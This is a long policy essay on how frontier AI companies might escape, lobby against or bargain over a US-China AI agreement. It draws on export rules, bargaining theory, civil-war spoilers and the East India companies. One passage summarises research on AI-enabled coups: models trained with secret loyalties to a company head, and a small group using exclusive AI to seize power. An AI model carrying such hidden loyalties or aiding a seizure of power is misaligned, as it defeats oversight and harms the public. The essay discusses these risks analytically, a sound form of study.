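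Suppliers now need an American licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that they know provides a Chinese company with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". That is roughly 760 H100s by the conversion that Scher and colleagues use. The rule also covers companies from other countries under an American arms embargo, and chips already abroad can come under it if their use changes. Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power* reports that data centres already serving such companies have 90 days to obtain licences, and that Washington may restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion.

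The US Commerce Department's interim final rule on remote access to GPUs is aimed at Chinese customers and would do little to stop an American developer from building abroad. Shipments of advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licences, but Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that recipients with a headquarters or ultimate parent company in the United States are exempt. Exempt recipients must report monthly, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The exemption does give American companies a reason to remain based in the United States. If OpenAI moved its headquarters to Singapore, new chips for its data centres there would need a licence.

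Four days after the rule's release, Trump went further. "We're not going to allow companies to build data centers in other countries," he told reporters, then added that they could, but would face "a tremendous tax". *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas* (Mollman, 2026) reports that he singled out a project in Finland and admitted he had not yet told his officials about the idea. *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries* (Daly and Cooper, 2026) quotes his reason: "China will take all of them".

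Donald Trump said he wanted to ban American companies from building data centres overseas, but he had not made this a policy. IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Wants To Ban Us Firms From Building Overseas Data Centres* (2026) notes that the power to tax belongs to Congress and that Trump did not identify any authority of his own. A tax would make it more expensive to escape an agreement by moving abroad, but American companies also have ordinary reasons to build there. Some countries require them to store data locally, and customers overseas get faster service from nearby data centres. Opposition at home is another reason, as voters had favoured limits on data centres in 53 of 54 local ballot measures by 20 November.

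A US ban on companies building data centres abroad could also get in the way of a settlement. TVN24's *Trump i Xi porozumieli się w sprawie AI* reported that Trump announced the idea at the press conference where he described his agreement with Xi on joint safety mechanisms. If a later agreement promised other countries data centres on their own soil, the United States could not use its own companies to keep that promise while the ban was in force.

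### Splitting assets among several countries

A company might keep its headquarters in one country, its chips in another and its researchers in a third. Each government would then control only part of the business. Large companies often spread out to find customers, staff or cheap electricity, even if they have no intention of escaping an agreement. But a company that could shift work between countries would have a better alternative to complying whenever one of them made demands.

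*How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced during the intelligence explosion?*, an online post, recommends such an arrangement to benefit the host countries. It proposes that countries such as the United Kingdom and Japan build data centres with frontier companies in return for guaranteed access to their models. The post argues that this would also strengthen the companies against the US government, and gives that government's threats against Anthropic as an example of why they might want it.

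This protection would make the company depend on more governments. The British government, for example, could inspect, tax or cut off power to a data centre in Britain. A company with chips in five countries can threaten to leave any one of them, but it also has to satisfy all five governments.

Regulators can often detect a split company by tracing who pays for computing power and who uses it. The November chip rule adds together data centres that share work, and it covers intermediaries that train models for a restricted company. If a data centre cannot or will not provide enough information about its customers, a supplier must resolve the problem before sending it chips.

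Scher and colleagues' draft agreement covers research that a company splits across countries. Article VIII would forbid states to help prohibited research, including by funding, hosting, supervising or publishing it. The commentary gives the example of a company in one country whose employee in a second country operates chips in a third. Each of the three governments would have to stop the part that took place on its territory.

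This works well if all three governments have joined. If the chips are in a country outside the agreement, the other two governments can still prosecute the company and the employee, but nobody has promised to switch off the chips. The draft also sets a much lower threshold than the American rule, at sixteen H100s instead of about 760. This would leave far fewer places to hide a divided project, but governments would have to find and inspect many more sites.

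### Publishing the weights

A company that has a model's weights can put the model beyond the reach of any agreement simply by publishing them, as DeepSeek already does with its main models.

A company that published its model weights to escape an agreement would itself remain within the states' reach. Its executives would still face prosecution, and they would have given away something they could have sold. A company might publish anyway to weaken a competitor, to act on a belief that AI should be open to all, or to make a planned restriction pointless. An employee could also leak the weights against the company's wishes.

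Everyone would know about a public release at once, but it would be too late to stop it, so a government has to act beforehand by forbidding the release of certain models and limiting how many people can copy them. The United States has recently moved the other way. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the November chip rule removed an export control on the weights of advanced models. The Biden administration had introduced the control in January 2025 as part of a wider rule, which the Trump administration had already said it would not enforce. The control had exempted openly published weights.

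Scher and colleagues accept that states cannot stop people from using models that are already public. By their count, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the draft's limit by mid-2025, and many of these were open. The draft therefore limits further training of an existing model to 10²³ operations, and monitoring large chip clusters would help enforce this.

That would slow the improvement of published models but leave their current abilities available to anyone. Sixteen H100s, the most that the draft would leave unmonitored, are enough to run many of these models. The draft would do little for a state concerned about what a particular model could already do, such as help with cyberattacks, once that model's weights were published.

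### Staff who leave

A company's researchers could also leave and start again in a country outside the agreement. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, so people who resign can take with them the knowledge needed to build a rival. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies have around 5,000 technical staff and believe that a few hundred of them are critical. They quote David Luan, then head of an Amazon AI laboratory, who estimated in 2025 that fewer than 150 people could be trusted with a huge computing budget to develop a frontier model.

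Because there are so few of these researchers, governments could notice if many of them took jobs in the same place. The draft would let American and Chinese officials interview former researchers and track where they work. It would also protect whistleblowers, cancel any secrecy agreement that stopped them from reporting violations, and offer them asylum.

The departing staff would still need chips, which the controls on sales to outsiders would make hard to obtain. But they may need fewer chips over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by about two-thirds every year. If that continued for three years, a new firm could match an old model with about a twenty-seventh of the computation. They therefore want to ban research that makes training more efficient, as well as large training runs.

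Banning research would be difficult in a free country. Governments would have to watch thousands of people who had committed no offence, and punish some of them for work that universities now encourage. If a researcher moved to a country outside the agreement, their home state could charge them but could not easily arrest them. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might explore treating the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

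Paying people to stay might work better. After the Soviet Union collapsed, other governments supported the International Science and Technology Center, which gave weapons scientists peaceful work so that fewer would sell their skills abroad. AI researchers earn far more than Soviet physicists did, so a similar programme would cost more per person, but it would need to reach only a few people.

### Winning over the home government

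Instead of moving abroad, a company could try, often by legal means, to persuade its government to leave the agreement. It would need access to the officials who decide and an argument that appealed to them, such as the claim that a foreign rival was cheating.

*Oligarchic sovereignty* (Atal, Taggart and colleagues, 2025), a collection of essays, describes how technology owners acquire this influence. Atal writes that technology billionaires gave nearly $400 million to Trump's 2024 campaign. She also points to shares that carry extra votes for founders. A founder with such shares can pursue political aims even when they reduce profits, because the other shareholders cannot easily remove them. In her view, these owners increasingly want to direct the state's power rather than escape it.

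In the same collection, Taggart and Schindler argue that governments also conscript technology companies into national projects, and mention that the Trump administration reprimanded Apple for not moving its supply chain to the United States. The two accounts are compatible, because a company can have great influence over one policy while the same government forces it to accept another.

Finke expects companies to focus on the moments when an agreement can change. If a treaty expires on a fixed date unless members renew it, developers know when to lobby and can prepare to expand as soon as it lapses. If the limits loosen once members judge that AI is safe enough, companies will work to meet the formal test, whether or not the danger has passed.

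Lobbying registers and campaign records reveal some of this influence, but they cannot show whether officials gave in to a company or sincerely changed their minds. Other states would face the same withdrawal in either case. The United States left a nuclear missile treaty with Russia in 2019, accusing Moscow of violations, although the treaty had no end date.

The draft would allow a state to withdraw if "extraordinary events" had endangered its supreme interests. The state would have to give twelve months' notice and use that year to remove its large chip clusters or make them permanently unusable. Finke recommends only four months' notice for a similar agreement, because members might need to respond quickly if an outsider caught up. A longer period gives the remaining states more time to react, but a government that felt threatened might break the treaty rather than wait a year.

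A government under a company's influence might not need to withdraw from the treaty. The draft puts an executive council in charge, with the United States and China as its first members, and the council can act only if all its members agree. The American government could therefore block a surprise inspection of an American company. If companies persuaded both governments, the council could raise the training limits for every member.

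The draft does least to block this route. Article XII would still let other states act against an American data centre, but few would dare to attack a nuclear power. An act of Congress would help block it, since a president could not revoke the act alone. Competing companies would also help if they had already adapted to the limits and did not want a rival released from them.

### Outgrowing the state

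The most extreme possibility is that a company, or a few people who run it, becomes strong enough to ignore its government. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how a small group could use advanced AI to seize power. Rulers and plotters have always depended on soldiers and officials, who can refuse to cooperate. The essay argues that AI could remove this check by doing their work.

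The paper describes three main dangers. AI systems might be openly loyal to one leader, they might have secret loyalties that their developer trained into them, or a small group might have sole access to AI abilities such as designing weapons and planning cyberattacks. The head of an AI company could, for example, hide a loyalty to himself in a model that the armed forces later used in their weapons. A group far enough ahead in AI could also use it to build its own weapons.

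To escape an agreement between states, a company would need far better AI than anyone else had and a way to turn it into physical force. Governments could look for warning signs, such as a large gap between the models a company uses internally and those it sells, or a few executives with access to systems that nobody else can examine. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that independent experts test models for secret loyalties, and that several groups, including parts of government, have access to the most powerful systems. The tests could miss a secret loyalty, because nobody can yet reliably determine a model's aims from its weights.

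For now, states are much stronger than companies, as Anthropic's quick compliance with the June export order showed. Efforts to create private territory have also gone badly. Atal describes a 2021 proposal in Nevada to let technology companies run their own local governments, which the governor soon dropped after a public backlash. Praxis, a venture backed by technology investors, has tried and so far failed to acquire Greenland.

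Those failures are weak evidence of what a company could do with superintelligent AI, which none has yet had. Scher and colleagues warn that, on the present course, between one and ten people might control it, with little public oversight. Their draft agreement is meant to stop development before that point. If it failed, its inspections and sanctions would be useless against a company that could defeat the states enforcing them.

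Tighter government control of the company would not necessarily remove the danger. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar warn that a head of state could use AI to seize power in the same way a company executive could. A president who had nationalised every frontier developer would be well placed to demand systems that obeyed only him. The government that signed the settlement might then no longer answer to its own courts or legislature, and other states might have no independent company in that country to warn them.

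## When adding a company helps or harms the bargain

A company that can evade an agreement, or talk its government out of one, has bargaining power, because the states would be better off if it cooperated. They could offer it a seat and a share of the gains in return for its cooperation, or they could leave it out and rely on its home state to control it. Theories of bargaining, developed largely to explain wars, help show when each choice is better.

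### Why states miss bargains that would suit them both

An actor's outside option is what it gets if it stays out of an agreement, and a settlement has to offer at least that much to every actor who is free to refuse. A veto player is an actor who can block an agreement, or make it collapse later, by withholding consent. The American and Chinese governments would be veto players in an AI settlement. A frontier company would be one only if it could block or collapse the settlement and its home state could not stop it.

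Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why rational governments ever fight when a negotiated deal would save both sides the costs of war. Suppose state A has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war against state B over territory worth 100, and fighting would cost each side 10. On average, A would get 50 from the war and B would get 30. Any division that gives A between 50 and 70 is better for both than fighting. Fearon proved that such a range exists under very broad conditions, so governments that fight anyway must have failed to find a deal in that range or been unable to trust one.

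The parties may fail to find a bargain because each side knows things about its own strength that the other doesn't, and has reason to exaggerate. Before the war of 1904, Russia's leaders made no real concessions to Japan because they were almost certain they would win. Japan's chief of staff, who had much better intelligence, put the odds at fifty-fifty. Japan could not correct Russia's mistake because the Russians had no reason to believe what it told them, and explaining how it planned to win might have ruined the plan.

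Governments may also be unable to trust a deal because of a commitment problem, in which one side knows that the other will later be able and tempted to break the deal. In 1939, Finland refused to cede some tiny islands that Stalin seems to have wanted for the defence of Leningrad, because the Finns feared he would use them to press for more. A bloody war followed. States might likewise hesitate to give a frontier company a vote or more compute in exchange for its signature, because either would increase its bargaining power in the next negotiation.

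A vote in a governing body, like a throne, can seem impossible to divide. Fearon doubted that such indivisibility explains many wars, because governments can usually compensate the loser with something else. Powell (2006) argues that these cases are really commitment problems. A company that could not have a vote might accept money or a contract instead, provided it trusted the states to keep paying.

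### Bargaining at home and abroad

Fearon's model treats each state as a single actor. Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, described negotiation as a game that leaders play on two levels at once. They bargain with foreign governments, and they need their constituents at home to ratify the result, either formally, as in a US Senate vote, or informally. Putnam called the set of agreements that would pass at home a leader's "win-set". Two governments can reach a lasting agreement only if their win-sets overlap.

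Domestic pressure can help an international agreement as well as hinder it. At the Bonn summit of 1978, West Germany agreed to stimulate its economy and the United States agreed to let domestic oil prices rise. In each government, a minority already wanted the measure that foreigners were demanding, and the deal helped that minority prevail. AI companies that had already adapted to a treaty's limits could similarly help it win support in Washington.

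Putnam also distinguished deliberately breaking a promise from involuntary defection, in which a leader cannot carry out a promise because people at home refuse. Woodrow Wilson negotiated the Treaty of Versailles but could not get it through the Senate. A frontier company could cause the same kind of failure after ratification if it secretly exceeded a training limit that the US government had sincerely promised.

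A government can also gain from its own companies' resistance to a deal. If an American negotiator can credibly say that the leading developers would fight any stricter limit, China may settle for a looser one. China would then have reason to ask for the companies' own commitments, or at least evidence of what they would accept, so that the American side could not exaggerate their resistance.

### An illustrative bargain

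This example uses invented figures to show how the considerations fit together. Two states get a combined 70 if they make no deal. If they make a deal and the company obeys it, the states get 90 and the company gets 10, for a total of 100. If the company defects, the states get 60 and the company gets 25. The states are risk-neutral, meaning they value a gamble at its average result.

Suppose first that the states leave the company out. Its home state can compel it to obey with probability *p*, which depends on what the company controls and what the state can make it do. With that probability the states get 90, and otherwise they get 60:

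90*p* + 60(1 − *p*) = 60 + 30*p*

Alternatively, they can buy the company's consent at a price *x*. This covers everything they give up to win the company over, including any influence over the rules. If the company then obeys, the states keep 100 − *x*. Buying consent is better for them than leaving the company out when

*p* < (40 − *x*) / 30

If the company demands 25, as much as it could get by defecting, the states should pay when *p* is below one half. They would never pay more than 30, because that would leave them with less than the 70 they could have without a deal.

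| Chance that the home state can compel the company | States' result if they leave it out | States' result if they buy its consent for 25 | States' result with no deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 66 | 75 | 70 |
| 40% | 72 | 75 | 70 |
| 50% | 75 | 75 | 70 |
| 80% | 84 | 75 | 70 |

In the top row, a deal that leaves the company out is worse than no deal, as it is whenever *p* is below one third. If a home state has so little power over its companies, other governments should refuse an agreement that relies on its promise to control them.

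The company might also settle for less than 25. If the states left it out, it would get 10 when its home state managed to compel it and 25 otherwise, an average of 25 − 15*p*, or 17.5 at *p* = 0.5. If the company accepted 17.5 to join, the states would keep 82.5 instead of the 75 they could expect without it. Such a deal is possible whenever the home state's control is imperfect, because defection reduces the states' payoff by 30 and raises the company's by only 15.

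A company that had accepted 17.5 would keep its word partly because its home state might catch it cheating. If that threat disappeared after the signing, the company could get 25 by cheating, so giving it a seat cannot replace enforcement. A strong home state makes the company's consent less necessary and reduces what the company must be offered for it.

The more harm defection would do, the stronger the case for paying the company. If a single secret training run could leave the states with 6 instead of 60, they would do better to pay 25 unless their chance of compelling the company was above about 82 per cent. Governments that dislike risk would pay even if their chance was somewhat higher. If the company's defection left the states with 80, they should leave it out however weak its home state was.

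The states must also decide who pays the company. Suppose they would share the 100 equally and each gets 35 without a deal. The company is American and asks for 25. If the United States paid all of it, it would keep only 25, less than it gets without a deal. It can therefore contribute at most 15, and China would have to contribute at least 10. China would then be paying, in money or concessions, for an American company to obey a treaty that the United States had signed. That may be hard to accept in China even if the deal still leaves it better off.

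Finally, the states may not know how much the company could gain by defecting. Suppose the gain is either 15 or 25, with equal probability, and the states will make only one offer. Offering 25 would leave them with 75 for certain. Offering 15 would leave them with 85 if the company accepted and 70 if it refused, an average of 77.5. Risk-neutral states would therefore offer 15, and half the time they would lose a bargain that would have suited everyone. They could make a better offer after a refusal, but a company that expected this would refuse the first offer even if its true gain was only 15.

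Officials who could inspect the company's systems would make this mistake less often. A company's willingness to allow inspections before the price is fixed would also be some evidence that it is not exaggerating its options, since a company that was exaggerating would have more to lose from inspection.

### More than one company

Now suppose there are two companies, and either could gain 25 by spoiling the deal. Buying the consent of both would cost 50 and leave the states with 50, so the deal fails, although the states would have paid either company if it had been the only one. The companies could not save the deal by offering to sign for 15 each, because each could still get 25 by cheating afterwards.

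The states could try to go ahead without either company. If one defection is enough to reduce their result to 60, and the home states' chances of success are independent of each other, the states would get 60 + 30*p*² on average. This exceeds 70 only if *p* is above about 58 per cent for each company, compared with 33 per cent with one company. With five companies, the threshold would be about 80 per cent. Assuming independence is pessimistic for companies that share a home state, since a government with good inspectors and clear laws for one company would probably have them for the others.

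Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) considers agreements made before anyone knows who will benefit most from advanced AI. It notes that collective deals are harder to negotiate because any one participant can threaten to hold out for better terms, and coordination costs rise with the number of parties. A frontier company would want to sign last, after the states had paid the others, because its refusal would then waste the most.

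Competition between the companies could make the problem smaller. A company that breaks a training limit gains a lot if its rivals obey, but perhaps very little if they all break it. Each might accept a modest payment to comply if guaranteed that the others would be bound too. The states could also reduce the gain from cheating, for example by monitoring compute closely enough to catch a secret training run early. In the example, paying both companies to comply becomes worthwhile once each can gain less than 15 by cheating.

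### A company that grows stronger

A payment that is enough today may not be enough later. If the figures are yearly amounts and the company's gain from defection grows by a fifth each year as its models improve, while everything else stays the same, a payment of 25 keeps the company compliant in the first year. In the second year it needs 30, which leaves the states no better off than without a deal. In the third year it could gain 36 by defecting, and any payment large enough to prevent that would make the deal worse for the states than having none. The company would have even less reason to comply if the states had paid it once at the start.

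Fearon analysed the same difficulty between a declining state and a rising one. In his model, two states divide something of value in every period. Suppose each period is a year, the stake is worth 1 a year, and each state values next year's share at 90 per cent of this year's, so that the whole future is worth 10. Suppose also that state A has a 30 per cent chance of winning a war this year and a 70 per cent chance from next year onwards, and that state B would lose 2 by fighting. If B attacks now, it can expect 70 per cent of the future minus that loss, or 5. If B waits, A will be strong enough to demand 90 per cent of the stake every year. Even if A gave up the whole stake this year, B would get only 1 now and 0.9 from all later years, a total of 1.9.

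B therefore attacks, although both would be better off with a permanent division that gave A 40 per cent. A cannot make a believable promise to keep to 40 per cent once it is able to demand 90. In general, B attacks when

δ*w*₂ − *w*₁ > *c*(1 − δ)²

where *w*₁ and *w*₂ are A's chances of winning now and later, δ is the weight that the states give to the next year, and *c* is B's cost of fighting. B does not have to fear an invasion or doubt A's motives. It fights because it expects A to use its new strength in later bargaining.

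In an AI settlement, the states could be in B's position and a fast-growing company in A's. Governments that expected to lose control of a company might prefer to nationalise it or break it up while they still could, even if it sincerely offered to cooperate. The online post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's reasoning to states racing to build superintelligence and argues that commitment problems in particular create a significant risk of pre-emptive war.

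A rising actor can sometimes avoid this by giving up part of its new strength. Fearon cites the European powers' practice of allowing one another compensating gains when one of them took territory. A company could similarly place its compute above a certain amount under the joint control of several governments, so that its gain from defection stopped growing. This would reassure the states more than a promise of good behaviour, though the company would give up the asset that made its consent valuable.

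Making the deal early may also help, because nobody yet knows who will be strongest. Forethought gives the example of two great powers with 10 units of resources each and equal chances of dominating the world. The winner would end up with 10,000 units and the loser with 1. If each government cares about the order of magnitude of its resources, the gamble is worth as much to it as a guaranteed 100 units, while an equal split would give it 5,000. Each would accept an equal split unless its own chance of winning was above about 92 per cent. Forethought says the argument could also apply to companies.

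But the uncertainty ends, and once one participant becomes confident that it could take most of the resources by defecting, Forethought expects it to have a strong reason to do so. The remedies it discusses include agreements that expire after a set time or cover only some resources, and growth in step, so that the others can punish a small violation before it becomes decisive. The threat of punishment deters only a participant that would still be exposed to it. Fearon compares the problem to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than have a gunfight, but who would each most like to shoot the other in the back. If one act of cheating could win everything, repeated dealings would not keep either of them honest.

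### Evidence from civil wars

Mediators in civil wars regularly have to decide whether to bargain with private groups that could wreck an agreement, and they have no settled method for deciding. Lanz (2011), in *Who Gets a Seat at the Table*, describes the controversies over whether Hamas should join the Middle East peace process and whether negotiations with the Taliban were feasible. Salzman (2008), in *Armed Groups in Peace Processes*, examined the process that ended the Second Congolese War and found no clear strategy for choosing which armed groups to include.

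In *Spoiler Problems in Peace Processes*, Stedman (2000) calls leaders who use violence to undermine a peace process "spoilers". An inside spoiler signs the agreement and then fails to carry it out, usually by stealth, while an outside spoiler attacks it openly. Stedman compares cases in which international mediators succeeded and failed. In Angola, Jonas Savimbi signed a peace agreement, lost the 1992 election and went back to war, and about 300,000 people died. In Mozambique, the rebel movement RENAMO stalled on its commitments, but the United Nations met its costly demands, and it eventually disarmed and accepted defeat in an election.

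Stedman explains such differences partly by what the spoilers wanted. Mediators can include spoilers with limited aims by meeting those aims. A greedy spoiler asks for more whenever it expects little loss or risk, so mediators have to constrain it as well as satisfy it. A spoiler who wants total power will treat any agreement as a tactic, so others have to defeat or marginalize it. By this standard, a company that wanted fair access to foreign markets would be easy to include, but a founder who wanted sole control of superintelligence would not, and a seat could give him useful information about the other parties.

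Stedman calls these findings provisional. They rest on a handful of cases, and Savimbi's aims were easier to judge after he returned to war than when he signed. The treatment of one spoiler can also affect another. In Rwanda, the United Nations threatened to withdraw its peacekeepers to make President Juvénal Habyarimana carry out the agreement he had signed. The threat put pressure on him but encouraged Hutu extremists outside the agreement, and a genocide followed.

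Larger sets of cases support the idea that more veto players make agreement harder. *Veto Players and Civil War Duration* (Cunningham, 2006) used monthly data on the parties to civil wars since the Second World War and found that wars lasted longer when more actors had to approve a settlement. Cunningham argues that with more such actors, fewer agreements satisfy everyone, more information stays hidden, and each actor has an incentive to hold out, which is close to the arithmetic of the two companies.

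Cunningham's later book covers more than 200 civil wars. In one chapter, *The effects of veto players on conflict severity* (2012), he reports that a war with four veto players is nearly four times as likely to last thirteen years as a war with two. Peace was also shorter after wars with more veto players. Part of the relationship could run the other way, because a long war gives new armed groups time to form. Monthly data on when each group was active help address this, but they cannot rule out that some other factor both draws many groups into a conflict and makes it hard to settle.

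Cunningham counts groups that can block a settlement, whether or not they have a place in the talks. His results are therefore a reason not to create a new veto player, but they are not evidence that inviting an existing one does harm. If the United States could reliably compel OpenAI to obey, giving OpenAI a vote would add a veto player. If it could not, OpenAI would already be one, whether or not the agreement named it.

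The evidence on leaving groups out is mixed. Nilsson (2008), in *Partial Peace*, found that governments and rebel groups that signed a settlement tended to keep the peace with one another even when excluded groups kept fighting. A research summary by the War Prevention Initiative, which draws on Chad and the Philippines, argues that excluded groups are more likely to return to fighting. Both can be true, because a partial settlement can survive violence that the signatories expected and can tolerate. Whether an AI settlement could survive one uncooperative company would depend on how much damage that company could do. States could tolerate a firm that underpaid its share into an international fund much more easily than one that secretly trained a model able to design weapons.

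### How far companies resemble armed groups

Like a rebel group, a frontier company has its own leaders and aims, controls something that states need, and can break its promises. In *Actor Fragmentation and Civil War Bargaining*, Kathleen Cunningham (2013) found that more divided self-determination movements were much more likely to end up in civil war, which she attributes to greater commitment and information problems. Researchers who rejected their company's deal could divide it in a similar way.

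Companies are mostly easier to deal with than rebels. Rebels often control territory that the government cannot enter, whereas a company's offices and data centres are usually where the police can reach them. Rebels who disarm may fear being killed, and no payment fully removes that fear. A company that accepts inspections risks losing money and secrets, and states can compensate it for much of that. Companies can also use courts and lobbyists. Cunningham, Gleditsch and Salehyan (2009, *It Takes Two*) expected civil wars to be shorter when potential rebels had political alternatives to violence, and their data supported many of their predictions.

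In some ways companies could be harder to settle with than rebel groups. A civil war hurts the rebels as well as the government, which gives both a reason to settle, but a company may do very well while negotiations drag on. The nearest parallel may be a foreign state that joins someone else's civil war. *Blocking Resolution* (Cunningham 2010) found that wars lasted substantially longer when outside states intervened to pursue goals of their own. A company's abilities could also improve sharply between two rounds of talks, whereas a rebel army usually grows slowly enough for others to notice.

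Paying whoever could do the most damage to cooperate gives others a reason to become dangerous. In the example, a company could spend 2 on a data centre in a country outside the agreement to raise its gain from defection from 25 to 29. It would profit from building the data centre even if it never trained a model there, because the states would still pay up to 30. Smaller developers would notice what the larger ones had received. States could limit this incentive by fixing the price before companies had time to prepare, or by paying only for services they wanted, such as safety research and access for inspectors.

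## Companies that held state powers: the chartered trading companies

States have sometimes gone beyond buying a company's cooperation and given it some of their own powers. From about 1600, European governments granted chartered companies monopolies and public powers, which the companies used thousands of miles away. The English East India Company lasted 274 years, and by 1800 it ruled a fifth of the world. Governments had to decide whether to treat the companies' treaties and wars as their own.

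### What the charters granted

On 20 March 1602, the States General, the assembly of the seven Dutch provinces, merged several competing firms into the Dutch East India Company. It gave as its reason, in the charter's opening lines, that the country owed its prosperity mainly to trade (Reynders and Gerritsen, 2009, *A Translation of the Charter of the Dutch East India Company*). For 21 years, no other Dutch firm could trade between the Cape of Good Hope and the Straits of Magellan, according to Hydro International's *1602 Charter of the Dutch East India Company (VOC) Online*.

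The company's public powers came from article 35 of its charter, which allowed it to make agreements with Asian rulers in the name of the States General, build forts, and appoint governors, soldiers and judges. *The Rise of the Company-State* describes the article as buried among dry clauses on the structure of the business. Company officers used it to make dozens of treaties that promised local rulers protection and required them to hand over their spices at a fixed price. In one contract that World History Commons translates, the Dutch commander acts for both the States General and the company's directors.

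The English company's charter of 1600 was weaker. It let the company make laws, as long as they did not conflict with England's, and punish offenders. Later charters let it raise its own forces and make peace with non-Christian rulers from 1661, and gave it Bombay in 1669 and the right to mint money in 1677.

Distance made these grants attractive. A voyage from Europe to Asia took about five months, so no government could direct a war or a negotiation there. In *Outsourcing Empire* (2020), Andrew Phillips and Jason Sharman explain that rulers used companies to pursue trade and conquest "without direct government finance or control". Rulers avoided the expense but gave up control, and a company officer could start a war and end it before anyone in London or Amsterdam knew about it.

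### The accord of 1619

The two companies soon fought each other over the cloves, nutmeg and mace of the Moluccas, Amboyna and the Banda Islands, in what is now eastern Indonesia. Their governments wanted the fighting to stop because the Dutch truce with Spain would expire in 1621 and James I of England wanted a closer alliance with the Dutch after the Thirty Years' War broke out in 1618. Negotiators for the two sides concluded a treaty in London in July 1619 (Ruoss 2017, *Competitive Collaboration*).

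The English company would get a third of the islands' spice trade and the Dutch company two-thirds. A Council of Defence, with four members from each company, would direct a joint fleet of twenty warships against Spain and Portugal. The companies would forgive past injuries, and the arrangement would last twenty years.

Directors of both companies sat on the negotiating commissions, and the treaty required both the companies and the governments to ratify it. The English company's minutes, in British History Online's *East Indies, China and Japan*, show that it ratified the treaty in August. But the negotiators had postponed the question of whether the English could have forts. The company had petitioned King James against the postponement because it feared that the Dutch would eventually shut it out. James sent word that if the Dutch refused the company fair terms, the quarrel would become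 the state's.

News of the treaty reached Java in March 1620 and infuriated Jan Pietersz. Coen, the Dutch company's governor-general in Asia. He asked his directors why the English should have a third of the spices when they had "not a grain of sand on the beach" in the islands. Coen commanded the Dutch ships and forts on which the treaty relied. The Council of Defence met at his headquarters in Batavia (now Jakarta), where the English had to live as tenants. Dutch ships sometimes missed meetings with the joint fleet, and Coen warned one of his governors to trust the English no more than a public enemy.

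The English also broke the treaty, because they could not afford to maintain their ten warships. British History Online's *Preface* to the state papers of 1622 to 1624, written in 1878 by the archivist W. Noel Sainsbury, notes that the two sides had to reopen negotiations in less than twenty months. The talks dragged on until January 1623, when the two governments agreed on fourteen new articles. The English negotiators had called the future regulation of trade the most important point, but in the end they left it to the merchants.

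A few weeks later, before this second agreement could have reached Asia, the Dutch governor of Amboyna arrested a Japanese soldier employed by his company who had asked about the castle's guard. Under torture, the soldier said that the English merchants on the island planned to seize the castle. The Dutch tortured most of the merchants as well and beheaded ten of them, along with nine Japanese and a Portuguese.

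English investigators thought such a plot nearly impossible. About twelve Englishmen were on the island, with three swords and two muskets between them, while the castle had 200 Dutch soldiers. Ruoss notes that Dutch historians have nevertheless tended to accept the Dutch company's account.

When the English protested, Coen's successor replied that the governor of Amboyna had his authority from the States General. The English argued that only the joint Council of Defence could have tried the merchants. James threatened to seize Dutch ships, but he took care to distinguish the Dutch government from the company's directors. In June 1624, weeks after the news arrived, he agreed to pay for 6,000 soldiers to defend the Dutch against Spain. The English company wanted nothing more to do with joint trade. It received no compensation until 1654, when arbitrators ordered the Dutch company to pay it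 £85,000 after the first war between the two countries.

The companies wrecked the trade agreement, but the alliance between their governments survived. Ruoss also thinks the treaty was badly designed, because its drafters knew little about trade in Southeast Asia. Company directors took part in the negotiations, but this did not solve the problem, because they were in Europe and the man who had to share the spices was in Java. Making the companies ratify the treaty therefore achieved little. An AI company's board could similarly sign an agreement that the people who run its training opposed, although, unlike the directors in Europe, it could dismiss them the same day.

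Companies could also keep the peace. According to *Calling the shots*, which covers the years around 1656, both companies nominally observed the peace of 1654 in Asia, though their commercial rivalry continued.

### Bengal and the company's own authority

In June 1757, English East India Company troops under Robert Clive defeated the ruler of Bengal at Plassey. Eight years later, the Mughal emperor granted the company the right to collect taxes in Bengal, which had about ten million people, twice England's population. The company had until then relied on trading profits and borrowed money, and it now had a tax base that neither the Crown nor Parliament had given it.

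The company's directors began to describe its authority differently. Srivastava's *Corporate Sovereign Awakening and the Making of Modern State Sovereignty* (2022) traced the change through the records of all 16,740 meetings of the company's directors and shareholders between 1678 and 1795. She found that the directors seldom used the word "sovereignty" and mostly claimed authority by speaking of the company's "rights". She also counted how often the subject appeared on the directors' agenda from 1750 to 1775.

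The count rose around peace agreements with the French in 1753 and the Dutch in 1761, and again after the grant of Bengal's taxes. It was highest in 1773, when Parliament imposed new rules on the company. Srivastava concludes that "war awakens sovereigns". To make peace with another power, the directors had to state what belonged to the company and on whose authority, and they gradually came to believe these claims.

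The directors' wording changed too. In 1698, when Parliament was considering a rival company, they defended their "rights, privileges, and inheritances", terms for things they had been granted. In the dispute of 1773, they no longer mentioned privileges or inheritances and claimed the choice of officials in India as "their undoubted legal right". Warren Hastings, the governor-general in Bengal, went further. He argued that the company's authority over Benares, a territory it had acquired later, came from Mughal law and not from any act of Parliament.

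The study is unusually thorough because it covers so many meetings, but the count shows only how often the directors discussed the subject. The conclusion that they began making a different kind of claim depends on how Srivastava read particular passages. The directors still appealed to their charter in 1773, and they had reason to exaggerate because Parliament was trying to take away their powers.

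The change may also have begun earlier. In *The Company-State* (2011), Philip Stern argues that the company had acted as a government since the seventeenth century. Srivastava herself quotes a 1689 letter in which the directors told their officials that revenue "must make us a nation in India". Bengal gave the directors the means to act on an ambition they already had.

### How Britain took the powers back

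Parliament needed most of a century to undo what had happened in Bengal. The main steps were these:

| Year | What Parliament took | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| 1773 | Closer oversight, with a governor-general over the company's territories, in return for a £1.5 million bailout | The company had run out of money after wars, corruption and the loss of its American tea trade to smugglers |
| 1784 | Supervision of Indian government by six commissioners in London, and a ban on wars of conquest | Expensive wars and the directors' refusal to dismiss Hastings |
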